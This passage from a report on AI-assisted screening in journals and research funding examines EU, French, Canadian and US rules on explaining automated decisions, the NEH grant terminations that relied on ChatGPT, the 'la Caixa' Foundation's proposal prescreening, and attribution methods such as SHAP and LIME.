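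The judgment also sets no percentage at which someone "draws strongly" on a score. An editor who rejects 196 of 200 low-scoring papers appears to rely strongly on the score, but might have rejected the same papers without the software. The Court didn't have to decide which was true because the German court had already established how banks behaved. A journal or funder would have to produce its own evidence. For example, the "la Caixa" Foundation, which relies on human oversight of its AI screening, would need to show that its overseers can and do depart from the output.

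The effect on the person must also be significant. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment as examples. The Court's later case on credit scoring began with the refusal of a phone contract worth €10 a month, and the judges didn't question whether that was serious enough. The threshold may therefore be low, although nobody seems to have argued the point. A rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere the next day, whereas a rejected grant applicant may lose a year's income. Article 22 is therefore more likely to cover a funder that lets a score eliminate applicants than a journal that desk-rejects papers.

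If the screening fell under Article 22, it would also be unlawful without one of the exceptions, which is a bigger problem than having to write explanations. A journal might ask for explicit consent on its submission form. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful if an author can't submit without ticking the box.

### What "meaningful information" has to convey

The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union case, began when an operator refused a phone contract to a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had failed to explain the logic involved. The company had told her little more than that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it sent her actually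 indicated very good credit. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling nevertheless decided that the company had done enough, so CK went back to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to release a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

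The Court of Justice, however, held that under Article 15(1)(h) a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. The company must do this even if the system is complex. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. According to the judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let her express her view and contest the decision, which she can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

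The invented journal that marks methods, novelty and clarity could comply fairly easily by sending the author its simple formula and her three marks. If a neural network produced the score, the journal would have to find another way to explain it accurately.

The Court suggested that a national court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and several can be true of the same decision. The Court didn't say which change the organisation should mention, so a journal could comply by choosing the one that reveals least about its criteria.

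The words "actually applied" set a stricter requirement. If CK's real credit profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to her, the company had to explain the difference. Similarly, a journal couldn't comply by giving a plausible general account of how its screening works if the model had treated the manuscript in question differently. The law requires what this report calls faithfulness, so the journal needs some way to establish that its explanation is faithful.

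In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check that one's data are correct. The second right comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) and applies whether or not a human made the decision, so an author can use it without Article 22. She could ask for the 3.1 and for any facts the software extracted, such as the number of references it counted. She might not learn how the model combined those facts, but she could find out whether it had missed half her bibliography. For most authors this is probably the more useful right, because they don't first have to prove how much the editor relied on the score.

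Both rights are slow to enforce against an unwilling organisation. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's judgment, and the case then went back to a court in Vienna. An author would probably have published elsewhere or given up by then.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both claimed their methods were trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights in a commercial screening model could well qualify.

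Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. An organisation that thinks it should withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A journal therefore can't refuse an author's request just by replying that its software is proprietary, though the authority or court may still decide that the author shouldn't see the details.

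The same procedure applies to personal data about others, such as rival applicants for a grant. The Court has said that organisations should, wherever possible, give information in a way that respects other people's rights, but that those rights don't justify refusing to provide any information. For instance, a funder could tell an applicant her score, the cut-off and the distribution of other scores without identifying any rivals.

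### Does the AI Act add a right to explanation?

On paper, Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to what an author would want. It entitles a person affected by certain decisions to clear and meaningful explanations from the "deployer", the organisation using the AI system. These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need only be based on the system's output, so having a human sign the decision doesn't remove the duty to explain it.

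However, the right applies only to systems that the Act lists as high-risk, and only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for deciding university admissions, selecting job applicants and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. It does not include peer review or research funding, so tools that screen manuscripts or rank ordinary project grants are not high-risk under the list.

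It is less clear how the Act applies to fellowships. The entry on education may apply if a funder uses AI to choose doctoral students and the funder's choice determines who gets a university place. The entry on recruitment may apply if the fellowship is really a salaried job. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if they profile people.

An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes no difference to most journals and funders, because their screening tools aren't on the list.

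### Two governments that specify the contents

French law is more specific about what an explanation must contain. Under Article R.311-3-1-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, a person subject to an individual decision based on algorithmic processing can ask the public body for an intelligible explanation. The body must then tell her how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data were processed and where they came from, what parameters and any weights were applied to her case, and what operations the algorithm carried out. Secrets protected by law are exempt.

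In a hypothetical case, a French public funder might have to tell an applicant that a model ranked her proposal 212th of 240 and that the panel discussed only the top 120. She would then know that no panel member considered it, a fact that a letter about the proposal's scientific weaknesses would leave out. The French rule doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the sign-off problem largely disappears. But it doesn't prescribe how to measure the "degree" of contribution, and asking for the weights is of little use if the model has millions of them.

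In 2018, the French Constitutional Council ruled that a public body relying exclusively on an algorithm to make a decision must be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed the person's case. The body can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal bodies use to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. The duties increase with the system's assessed impact. Since its 2023 revision, the directive has required a plain-language explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service, if the system is above the lowest impact level. The explanation must describe the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria and operations, and the output, with whatever the person needs to interpret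 it. It must also justify the decision and give the principal factors behind it.

The Canadian list thus includes both the cause and the justification, as separate items. Neither country's rule binds a commercial publisher, but a journal could adopt either list.

### American agencies and the humanities grants

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give reasons for their decisions. An agency that denies a written request generally has to give prompt notice with a brief statement of the grounds. If someone challenges a decision in court, the agency must show that it examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation, a standard the Supreme Court set in a 1983 case about car safety. Judges assess the reasons the agency gave at the time and disregard justifications it offers later. These duties don't extend to private journals or foundations.

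When the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal funder, terminated grants, the stated reasons did not match the actual selection process. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) set out the facts in an opinion of 7 May 2026. In early 2025, following presidential orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, NEH staff rated existing grants for their connection with DEI and related subjects. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office in the White House, then took over the review, though neither had any experience of awarding grants.

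One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT on the grants that NEH staff had rated "N/A". He entered the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required the reply to begin with yes or no and fit in 120 characters. He didn't define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read any of the applications.

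The answers were often strange. One project was a history of how the plastics industry influenced American building codes. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because it showed the industry swaying municipal officials. ChatGPT also gave that label to a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, and connected the project with "Jewish thought". Fox added the answers to the termination spreadsheet in a column headed "DEI Rationale".

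NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the spreadsheet without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he noticed that some were poor. On 1 April 2025 he asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, and added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination notices, which ended more than 1,400 grants. McDonald had allowed his name to be typed at the bottom of the notices but hadn't typed it himself.

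In one version of the notice, NEH told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that it was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. The notice mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The historian of plastics couldn't have replied that her project had nothing to do with DEI, because nobody had told her that this was the objection.

Grantees and scholarly associations sued. The government at first gave the court a record of the decision containing 27 documents, none of which disclosed the selection criteria or any use of AI. In December 2025 the court held that the record must include all materials the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly", and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the ChatGPT rationales.

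In the May opinion, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. She found that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government. She permanently barred the terminations and ordered the government to rescind its letters, but The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* notes that she didn't order immediate payment.

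The ruling doesn't require funders to disclose AI use. The terminations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had written every rationale himself. The case also concerned grants already awarded, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The order about the record is more useful to a rejected applicant, because it implies that an agency's prompts and AI-generated rationales belong in the file a judge reviews if the decision-makers considered them. But the grantees had to sue to get those documents.

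It may also be hard to sue over poor reasons alone. The government argued that disputes over terminated grants are contract claims that belong in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon rejected this for claims based on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. But she noted that earlier in 2026 a federal appeals court had decided that a trial court couldn't hear Administrative Procedure Act claims in a case where it had ordered the government to restore access to grant money. A grantee whose only complaint is an inadequate explanation could face the same obstacle.

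The case is also the clearest example so far of a meaningless sign-off. McDonald had the title, and his name was on the letters, but he had neither the information to assess the recommendations nor the power to reject them. Anyone who claims that a human made the final decision should be able to show that the person had both.

### What journals and funders require of themselves

Journals' own rules mostly cover what authors and reviewers must disclose. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers, said in a 2023 position statement that AI tools can't be authors and that authors must disclose how they used them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors for a similar disclosure. Since January 2024 it has also told reviewers to get the journal's permission before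 using AI in a review.

Publishers differ in how they restrict reviewers' use of AI. In 2023, Elsevier introduced a policy telling reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools or use these tools to assess the science, and it put similar limits on editors. Springer Nature also asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts, but it allowed some AI support and asked them to declare it in their reports.

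| Policy | Who must act | What they must do | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE (2023) | Author | Disclose AI use in the paper | Editor and readers |
| ICMJE (2024) | Author | Disclose AI use on submission and in the paper | Editor and readers |
| ICMJE (2024) | Reviewer | Ask permission before using AI | Journal |
| Elsevier (2023) | Reviewer, editor | Not use generative AI to evaluate the paper | Nobody, if they comply |
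| Springer Nature (2023) | Reviewer | Declare any AI support in the report | Editor, and the author if she sees the report |

None of these provisions requires an explanation. A reviewer who declares that she "used an AI tool to support the evaluation" has complied with a disclosure rule, but the author still doesn't know whether the tool corrected the grammar or supplied the main objection. The disclosures mostly go to the journal, and none of the provisions in the table requires the journal to tell an author that its own software gave her paper a low score. The AAAI conference went further by labelling its AI reviews, so authors could at least see which comments a machine had written.

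COPE expects its members to describe their peer-review process openly, and a journal could reasonably include its screening software in that description. This would explain the system to everyone who submits, but not the outcome for any one paper.

Funders have concentrated on keeping applications confidential. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, adopted a similar ban for its assessors in 2024. If reviewers obey, their reviews contain no AI contribution to explain. But a ban on reviewers' use of chatbots does not explain how the funder itself uses software to match reviewers or sort proposals. As a federal agency, NIH still has the duty described above to give reasons, whatever its AI policy covers.

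The Research on Research Institute's 2025 handbook offers advice to funders that use AI in their own processes. The advice is voluntary, so an applicant can rely on it only if the funder has promised to follow it.

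## How can anyone tell how much a recommendation contributed to a decision?

French public bodies must tell people who ask how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. The most useful definition of a recommendation's contribution is the difference between the decision someone made and the one they would have made without the recommendation. Suppose the editor in the earlier example would have rejected the manuscript whatever its score. The score of 3.1 out of 10 then contributed nothing to the rejection, even if she mentions it in her notes. But if she would otherwise have sent the manuscript to reviewers, the score changed her decision from review to rejection, even if her letter discusses only the sample size.

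A large contribution can be legitimate. If software finds an arithmetical error that every reader missed, the author has little reason to complain that the paper would have passed without the software. But to judge whether to contest the recommendation or the editor's own reasoning, she needs to know which of them mattered.

The editor makes only one decision, with the recommendation in hand, so someone has to estimate what she would have decided without it. Asking her is unreliable, because people may not know what swayed them and she has a motive to say that she made up her own mind.

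### Recording a judgement before the advice

One method is to have a reviewer or editor record a judgement before seeing the advice and another one afterwards. Psychologists who study how people take advice summarise the change with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer gives a proposal 6, learns that the software gave it 3, and settles on 5. The weight of the advice is (5 − 6) / (3 − 6) = 1/3, because she moved one of the three points between her first score and the software's. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

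The weight alone doesn't show whether the decision changed. With a pass mark of 5.5, this reviewer's small change in score turned a pass into a fail. If she had started at 9 and given the same advice the same weight, she would have finished at 7, and the proposal would still have passed. For yes-or-no decisions, a journal can instead count how often editors change their minds. If an editor initially wants to send out 50 papers that the software scored low, and then rejects 20 of them after seeing the scores, the advice appears to have changed 40% of those decisions.

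Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since people also revise their opinions on a second look. A comparison group that judges twice without any advice would show how many. The formula is undefined when the initial judgement equals the advice, because it divides by zero.

A more practical problem is that the method changes the process it measures. An editor who has already written down a 6 may defend it, whereas in ordinary use she would see the software's score before opening the paper. She also has to assess every paper properly first, which uses up the time the software was meant to save.

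### Hiding the advice at random

A journal can avoid most of these problems by withholding the advice in randomly chosen cases. Suppose 200 manuscripts score below 4. The journal shows the editor the scores of 100, chosen at random, and hides the other 100 scores. She rejects 98 of the papers whose scores she can see and 70 of the rest. Random selection should make the two groups similar in quality, so the difference of 28 rejections is an estimate of the score's contribution.

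If the score never persuaded the editor to keep a paper she would otherwise have rejected, about 28 of the 98 rejections, or two in seven, would not have happened without the score. A journal could honestly give a rejected author that figure, but because the estimate is an average, the journal couldn't say whether that author's paper was one of the 28.

The example also shows why an override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, doesn't measure contribution. It records how often people disagree with the software after seeing its advice, but not what they would have thought without that advice. The editor overrode the software for only 2 of the 100 papers whose low scores she saw. If she had also rejected 98 of the papers whose scores she couldn't see, her override rate would still be 2%, which looks like almost complete deference, even though the score would have contributed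 nothing.

### Running the tool silently

A funder that hasn't yet adopted a tool can run it in the background while people decide as usual, without seeing its output. The funder then knows what people decided without the tool for every submission, which it never observes when the tool is in ordinary use.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes such a trial. The organisation developed an AI ranking tool alongside its 2025–2026 funding cycle and compared the tool's rankings with its usual choices. It tested the tool on more than 200 applications and found it about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying those that had won funding. It estimates that ranking the whole pool with the tool costs roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for its standard process.

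This is evidence of agreement, which is different from contributing to a decision. A tool that reproduced people's choices exactly would save money without changing any outcome. A silent run shows where the tool would have recommended something else, but not whether people would have followed it. To find out, a funder also has to show the output to some people and ask them what they would do, as the "la Caixa" Foundation did in 2022.

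### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

The Foundation's biomedical programme offers grants of up to €1 million for research in Spain and Portugal, and about one application in twenty succeeds. Because reviewers had complained about receiving immature proposals, the Foundation built a screening model to find proposals unlikely to win and suggest removing them before peer review.

In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024), Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues describe the system, which they helped to develop or run. It uses three language models that sort text into categories and don't write anything. The developers trained the models on the full texts of past proposals and peer reviewers' scores, leaving out personal and organisational data. Reviewers score proposals from 1 to 8. For the 2023 call, the models sorted proposals into a bottom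 class (below 5.54), a middle class, and a top class (above 6.19). The system suggests removing a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class.

Two people then check each flagged proposal. Both have served on the programme's selection committees and know what kind of project usually wins. If either has a reasonable doubt about the flag, the proposal still goes to peer review. Removing a proposal therefore requires five judgements that agree, three from models and two from people.

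In the 2022 call, the Foundation ran the models silently while all 546 proposals went through the traditional process. All three models flagged 116 proposals, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. The checkers received all 216, plus 13 that no model had flagged, and knew the batch was mixed. They rescued 30 proposals, none of which reached the final interviews in the real competition.

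It is unclear which proposals the 30 came from. The text describes checkers looking at the larger batch of 216, but the diagram subtracts 116 from 546 and adds back 30, which leaves 460 for peer review. If the diagram is right, the checkers confirmed 86 of the 116 unanimous flags, or 74%. If the 30 came from all 216, the checkers confirmed 186, or 86%, and the diagram overstates how many unanimously flagged proposals they restored. Science|Business reported that the model screened out around one in six applications to one of the biomedical calls, which would fit the diagram, since 86 is 15.8% of 546.

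The checkers also made two serious mistakes. They confirmed the removal of one flagged proposal that won a grant in the real competition. They would also have discarded one of the 13 unflagged proposals, and that one won a grant too. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, both projects looked very different from those that normally succeed. Peer reviewers had disagreed about the flagged one because some thought its impact would be too local.

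The Foundation put the system into actual use in 2023. An article in *Nature*, excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, gives the number of proposals flagged and the number rescued in the 2025 call. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) confirms the number removed, and its *Results of the Call* (2026) gives the corresponding number for the latest competition.

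| Call | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued by checkers | Removed before peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (silent run) | 546 | 116 by all three models | 30, source unclear | None (86 if the diagram is right) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | Not stated | Not stated | 78 |

One more applicant in 2026 withdrew after the model flagged the proposal.

### Every removal depended on a flag

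The checkers overrode the software on 36% of the proposals it flagged in 2023 and 38% in 2025. These substantial override rates are good evidence that the checkers don't simply approve whatever the software proposes. A reader might naturally conclude that people made the decisions and the software only advised them.

But the checkers looked only at flagged proposals. Every unflagged proposal that met the formal requirements went straight to peer review. If the models hadn't flagged the 63 proposals that the Foundation removed in 2023 and the 76 it removed in 2025, peer reviewers would have read all of them. The flag was therefore necessary for every removal at this stage, even though two people ratified each one. If the checkers had rescued more proposals, there would have been fewer removals, but each would still have depended on a flag.

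The checkers' decisions were also necessary, since either checker could have stopped a removal. Contributions defined this way don't have to add up to 100%, so it makes no sense to ask whether the model was responsible for, say, 60% of a removal and the people for 40%. The Foundation can truthfully say that no proposal was removed without human intervention, and an applicant can truthfully say that hers would have received a full review without the software. A notice that includes only one of these statements would mislead her.

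### Did the flag change who won a grant?

A flag that keeps a proposal out of peer review changes who gets funded only if that proposal would otherwise have won. If reviewers would have rejected it anyway, the same applicants get the money.

The rescued proposals are some evidence that this is rare. None of the 30 rescued in the silent run reached the interviews. Of the 35 rescued in 2023, one did, and it didn't win. About 80 proposals reach the interviews in a normal year, so six or seven of the 35 would have done so if they had been typical of the 430 that went to peer review in 2023. If the checkers rescued the better of the flagged proposals, as they meant to, the ones they left behind would presumably have done even worse. Proposals that only one or two of the models flagged in 2023 went through ordinary peer review, and only one of those reached the interviews. It didn't win either.

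This evidence uses the verdicts of the programme's own reviewers as the measure of success, and the models were trained on those reviewers' past scores. The models and reviewers may therefore share a bias against unusual work. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that an analysis of past evaluations found no systematic bias by characteristics such as gender or geography. This is more reassuring about bias against groups of applicants than about bias against kinds of proposals. The developers told the checkers plainly that the models have no evaluation criteria, only statistical similarities to earlier proposals, and may flag a project because it is innovative.

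Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the Foundation told *Nature*, in a passage excerpted in Briefly, that the removed proposals have "no chance of being finally selected". But in the silent run, one of the proposals that both models and checkers would have removed won a grant. If the diagram's count is right, the screening would have removed one winner among 86 proposals. At that rate, two or three of the 217 proposals removed in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 calls would have won grants. Because the rate is based on a single case, a rough calculation puts the plausible number anywhere from almost none to about 14. The rate may also have changed, since the developers retrain the models every year.

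Nobody can say which applicants those would be. Even the traditional process is a noisy guide to what would have happened, because proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between remote review and interview in the 2020 call. It also matters which part of the ranking a model screens. The consultancy Technopolis Group notes that the decisive choices in competitive calls often fall in the middle, whereas the Foundation uses its models to find proposals at the bottom. Technopolis also cites a 2026 study by Nagarajappa and colleagues of an Indian national funding programme as evidence that automated screening can exclude promising proposals before any expert reads them.

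Since the system went live, the Foundation no longer gets the kind of evidence that the silent run provided. A removed proposal never receives a peer-review score, so nobody learns whether it would have done well. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues add that later versions of the models will treat removed proposals as further examples of the bottom group. If the models and checkers wrongly remove an unusual project one year, that mistake can become training data for the next year's models.

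Random withholding would fix this with little extra reviewing. If the Foundation had sent 20 of the 122 flagged proposals from 2025, chosen by lot, directly to peer review, it would have needed about 60 reviews on top of the at least 1,914 it already needed for the 638 proposals that went forward. Twenty proposals are far too few to measure a difference in grants won, since only 34 of the 638 succeeded. But each of the 20 would have received a score, and after several years the Foundation would know how often the models' predictions were badly wrong and could stop labelling untested proposals as failures.

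### Would the checkers have objected without the flag?

The flag selects which proposals the checkers see, and it may also influence what they think of them. At a workshop the Foundation held after the 2022 trial, the checkers worried that they couldn't approach a proposal neutrally if they knew an algorithm had already discarded it, and they discussed not being told.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that checkers are under pressure to agree with the software. A checker who disagrees may feel that she has to defend a personal judgement, which she doesn't have to do if she agrees. They think this may explain why two experienced people confirmed the removal of a proposal that later won. Their remedy is to remind checkers that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. Sending a weak proposal to peer review wastes a few hours of reviewers' time, while removing a good one may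 deprive an applicant of a grant.

They reject hiding the flags because a checker who didn't know that a proposal was a candidate for removal couldn't simply ask whether there was a reasonable doubt about removing it, and would have to do something closer to a full review. This is a fair objection to hiding every flag, but a much smaller experiment would be enough to measure deference. The Foundation could give the same sample of flagged proposals to two pairs of checkers with the same instructions, telling one pair that the models had flagged every proposal and the other that the batch mixed flagged and unflagged proposals. If the first pair confirmed noticeably more removals, the label itself would be contributing to their decisions.

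The 13 unflagged proposals of 2022 were a step in this direction, but there were too few to answer the question, and they were probably better than the rest of the batch, since no model had flagged them. The checkers would still have discarded a future winner among them, which suggests that deference isn't the only problem. Checkers who look quickly for projects unlike the usual winners can make mistakes even without a flag.

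Some checkers doubted that the exercise was worthwhile, given how few proposals it removed. They suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. The Foundation replied that around 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a lottery at that point couldn't guarantee outstanding winners. It thought any reduction in the reviewers' workload was useful and that other programmes might benefit more.

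### What applicants learn, and what they can contest

In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues were most concerned about the lack of redress. Applicants could neither contest a confirmed removal nor resubmit the proposal in response to the checkers' comments. The researchers acknowledged that the Foundation's ordinary peer review and eligibility checks allowed no appeal either. But they concluded that the Foundation must create one for the new step, because the checkers read superficially and have an incentive to agree with the model.

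In its *Rules for Participation* for the 2025 call, the "la Caixa" Foundation told applicants that an AI model flags proposals with a very low probability of selection, that the model analyses text without personal data, and that two experts confirm or reverse each flag. The Foundation also cited the published account of the system. From this an applicant could work out that removal at the content stage always began with a flag. The rules excluded any appeal, but removal would not prevent anyone from taking part in future calls.

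That protection has since gone. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025), the Spanish announcement of the 2026 biomedical call, bars the leader and principal investigators of a proposal removed at the content stage from leading a proposal in the next edition. The Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) applies the ban and renews it for the following year. A flag can therefore now contribute to an applicant losing both her place in this year's peer review and her chance to lead a proposal next year.

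It causes the second loss only if peer reviewers would have scored the proposal high enough to avoid a ban. In the 2026 call, a score below 5.50 in remote review led to the same ban. A removed applicant whose proposal would have scored 5.8 therefore lost a year because of a wrong prediction, while one whose proposal would have scored 5.2 would have been banned anyway. The Foundation has raised the reviewers' threshold to 6.00 for the 2027 call, so more of the removed applicants would have faced a ban regardless. No removed applicant can show whether reviewers' scores would have led to a ban, because reviewers never scored the proposal.

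Applicants to the 2026 call could read in a summary on fundsforNGOs, a grant-listing site, that the content check combines algorithmic analysis with two human evaluators. On its results page, the Foundation says that two evaluators confirmed the AI flags that led to the 78 removals. It doesn't give the total number of flags, so outsiders can no longer calculate how often the checkers disagreed. On the page for the 2027 call, the Foundation describes the content check, without mentioning AI, as making sure that applications are ready for evaluation, and refers readers to its guidelines for more. Applicants whose proposals fail get an email.

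The guide to the "la Caixa" Foundation's separate HealthCare call also rules out appeals, but it describes only a format check at the eligibility stage, so it doesn't show how the biomedical screening works. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) reported that the Foundation planned to give the public access to the biomedical algorithm and to work on making its flags easier to explain. With access, an applicant could test a draft before submitting it and revise it if the models put it in the bottom class, but she would still have no one to ask for a second reading once the checkers had confirmed a flag.

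## Can post-hoc methods show why a screening model flagged a submission?

The "la Caixa" Foundation's three models classify a proposal without providing a reason. To explain a flag, someone has to examine the model's behaviour afterwards with a separate, post-hoc method. The most common type, feature attribution, assigns each part of the input, such as a word or a section, a share of the output. Many attribution methods leave out parts of the input and record how the output changes.

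### The Foundation's two charts

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe two charts meant for the people who check flagged proposals and, eventually, for applicants. Both charts show a score calculated from the model's output:

score = 1 − P(bottom class)

P(bottom class) is the model's estimate of the probability that a proposal belongs with those that reviewers scored lowest. The score is one minus this probability, so a probability of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this a "quality score", but the name overstates what it measures. The score combines the middle and top classes, so a proposal that the model places firmly in the middle can score as high as one it places firmly at the top.

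For the first chart, the model scores each section as if it were the whole proposal, and the chart compares that score with the average for the same section across the call. In the published example, the abstract, methodology and review of the state of the art did well, while the work plan, the ethical and social section, and the limitations section did badly.

For the second chart, the model scores the full text and then rescores it with one section removed. If the score falls, that section was raising it. In the published example, removing the state-of-the-art section lowered the score most, while removing the ethical and social section raised it.

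Each chart has one score per section, but a proposal is flagged only when all three models agree. The charts therefore can't show an applicant which model came closest to clearing her proposal.

### One section, three correct shares

The two charts can give very different impressions of the same section. Suppose a proposal has only a background section and a methods section. The model gives 0.2 to an empty document, 0.6 to either section alone, and 0.7 to both together. Adding the methods section raises the score by 0.4 if the document is empty, but by only 0.1 if the background section is already there.

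Adding the section to an empty document raises the score by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, but removing it from the full proposal lowers the score by only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The effects differ because the two sections overlap. Perhaps both describe the same promising pilot study, so either one can produce most of the score.

A third answer comes from the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in a method called SHAP. The idea is to add the sections one at a time, in every possible order, and average what a section adds when its turn comes. For section i, the formula is:

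φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sections, and the sum runs over every group S of sections that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the sections before i are exactly those in S. The second bracket is the change in score when i is added to S, where v(S) is the score of a text containing only the sections in S.

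With two sections there are only two orders. The methods section adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25.

| Method | Calculation | Share of the methods section | What an applicant might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored alone | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 | My methods section is strong |
| Left out | 0.7 − 0.6 | 0.1 | My methods section hardly matters |
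| Shapley value | (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.25 | My two sections matter equally |

All three figures are correct. The first measures what the section achieves by itself, the second measures what the proposal would lose without it, and the third is one way of splitting the credit between sections. Only the Shapley values of the two sections add up to 0.5, the difference in score between the full proposal and an empty one. The figures for sections scored alone add up to 0.8 because they count the overlap twice, and those for sections left out add up to 0.2 because they don't count it at all. An applicant who receives just one number, without being told what it measures, could easily revise the wrong section.

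The averaging in the Shapley value hides information she may need. Suppose a second invented proposal scores 0.2 when empty, 0.2 with either section alone, and 0.7 with both. Each section again has a Shapley value of 0.25, but cutting one to save space would lower the score by 0.5, compared with 0.1 in the first proposal.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many copies of a text with random parts deleted and gets the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily. The weight the sum gives each part of the text is the explanation. The method is called "local" because the sum need only be accurate for texts close to the original.

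LIME's result depends on how it weights each version of a document by closeness to the full text. The first invented proposal has four possible versions. If LIME weights them all equally, the methods section gets 0.25. If the full text has a weight of 1, each single section 0.5 and the empty document 0.1, the methods section gets 0.16. If the empty document has almost no weight, the methods section gets about 0.1. An applicant would probably never learn which weights the software used.

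Exact Shapley values also quickly become impractical to compute. Ten sections can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and the words of a 300-word abstract in more than 10⁹⁰, so software tests only a sample of them. By default, SHAP needs about 500 extra predictions to explain one output and LIME needs 5,000, according to Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*. A journal that pays for each query to a large language model would therefore pay for about half a million queries to explain 1,000 submissions with SHAP.

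### Texts that nobody would submit

The Foundation trained its models on complete proposals, but both charts depend on how the models respond to incomplete ones. No applicant submits a work plan on its own, so the training data included no such text, and the models' scores for it may be close to arbitrary.

This makes the result about the ethical and social section hard to interpret. The section may have resembled those in weak proposals, or the model may give odd results when a proposal has no such section. Either way, an applicant who took the chart as advice and deleted the section would be making a mistake, because human reviewers would notice that it was missing.

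The first chart partly allows for this problem by comparing each section with the same section in other proposals. If every work plan scores badly on its own, an applicant can see that hers is no worse than usual. The second chart compares a proposal only with itself. The developers could instead fill the gap with the corresponding section from several other proposals, one at a time. This would keep the text complete, but each version would describe two different projects.

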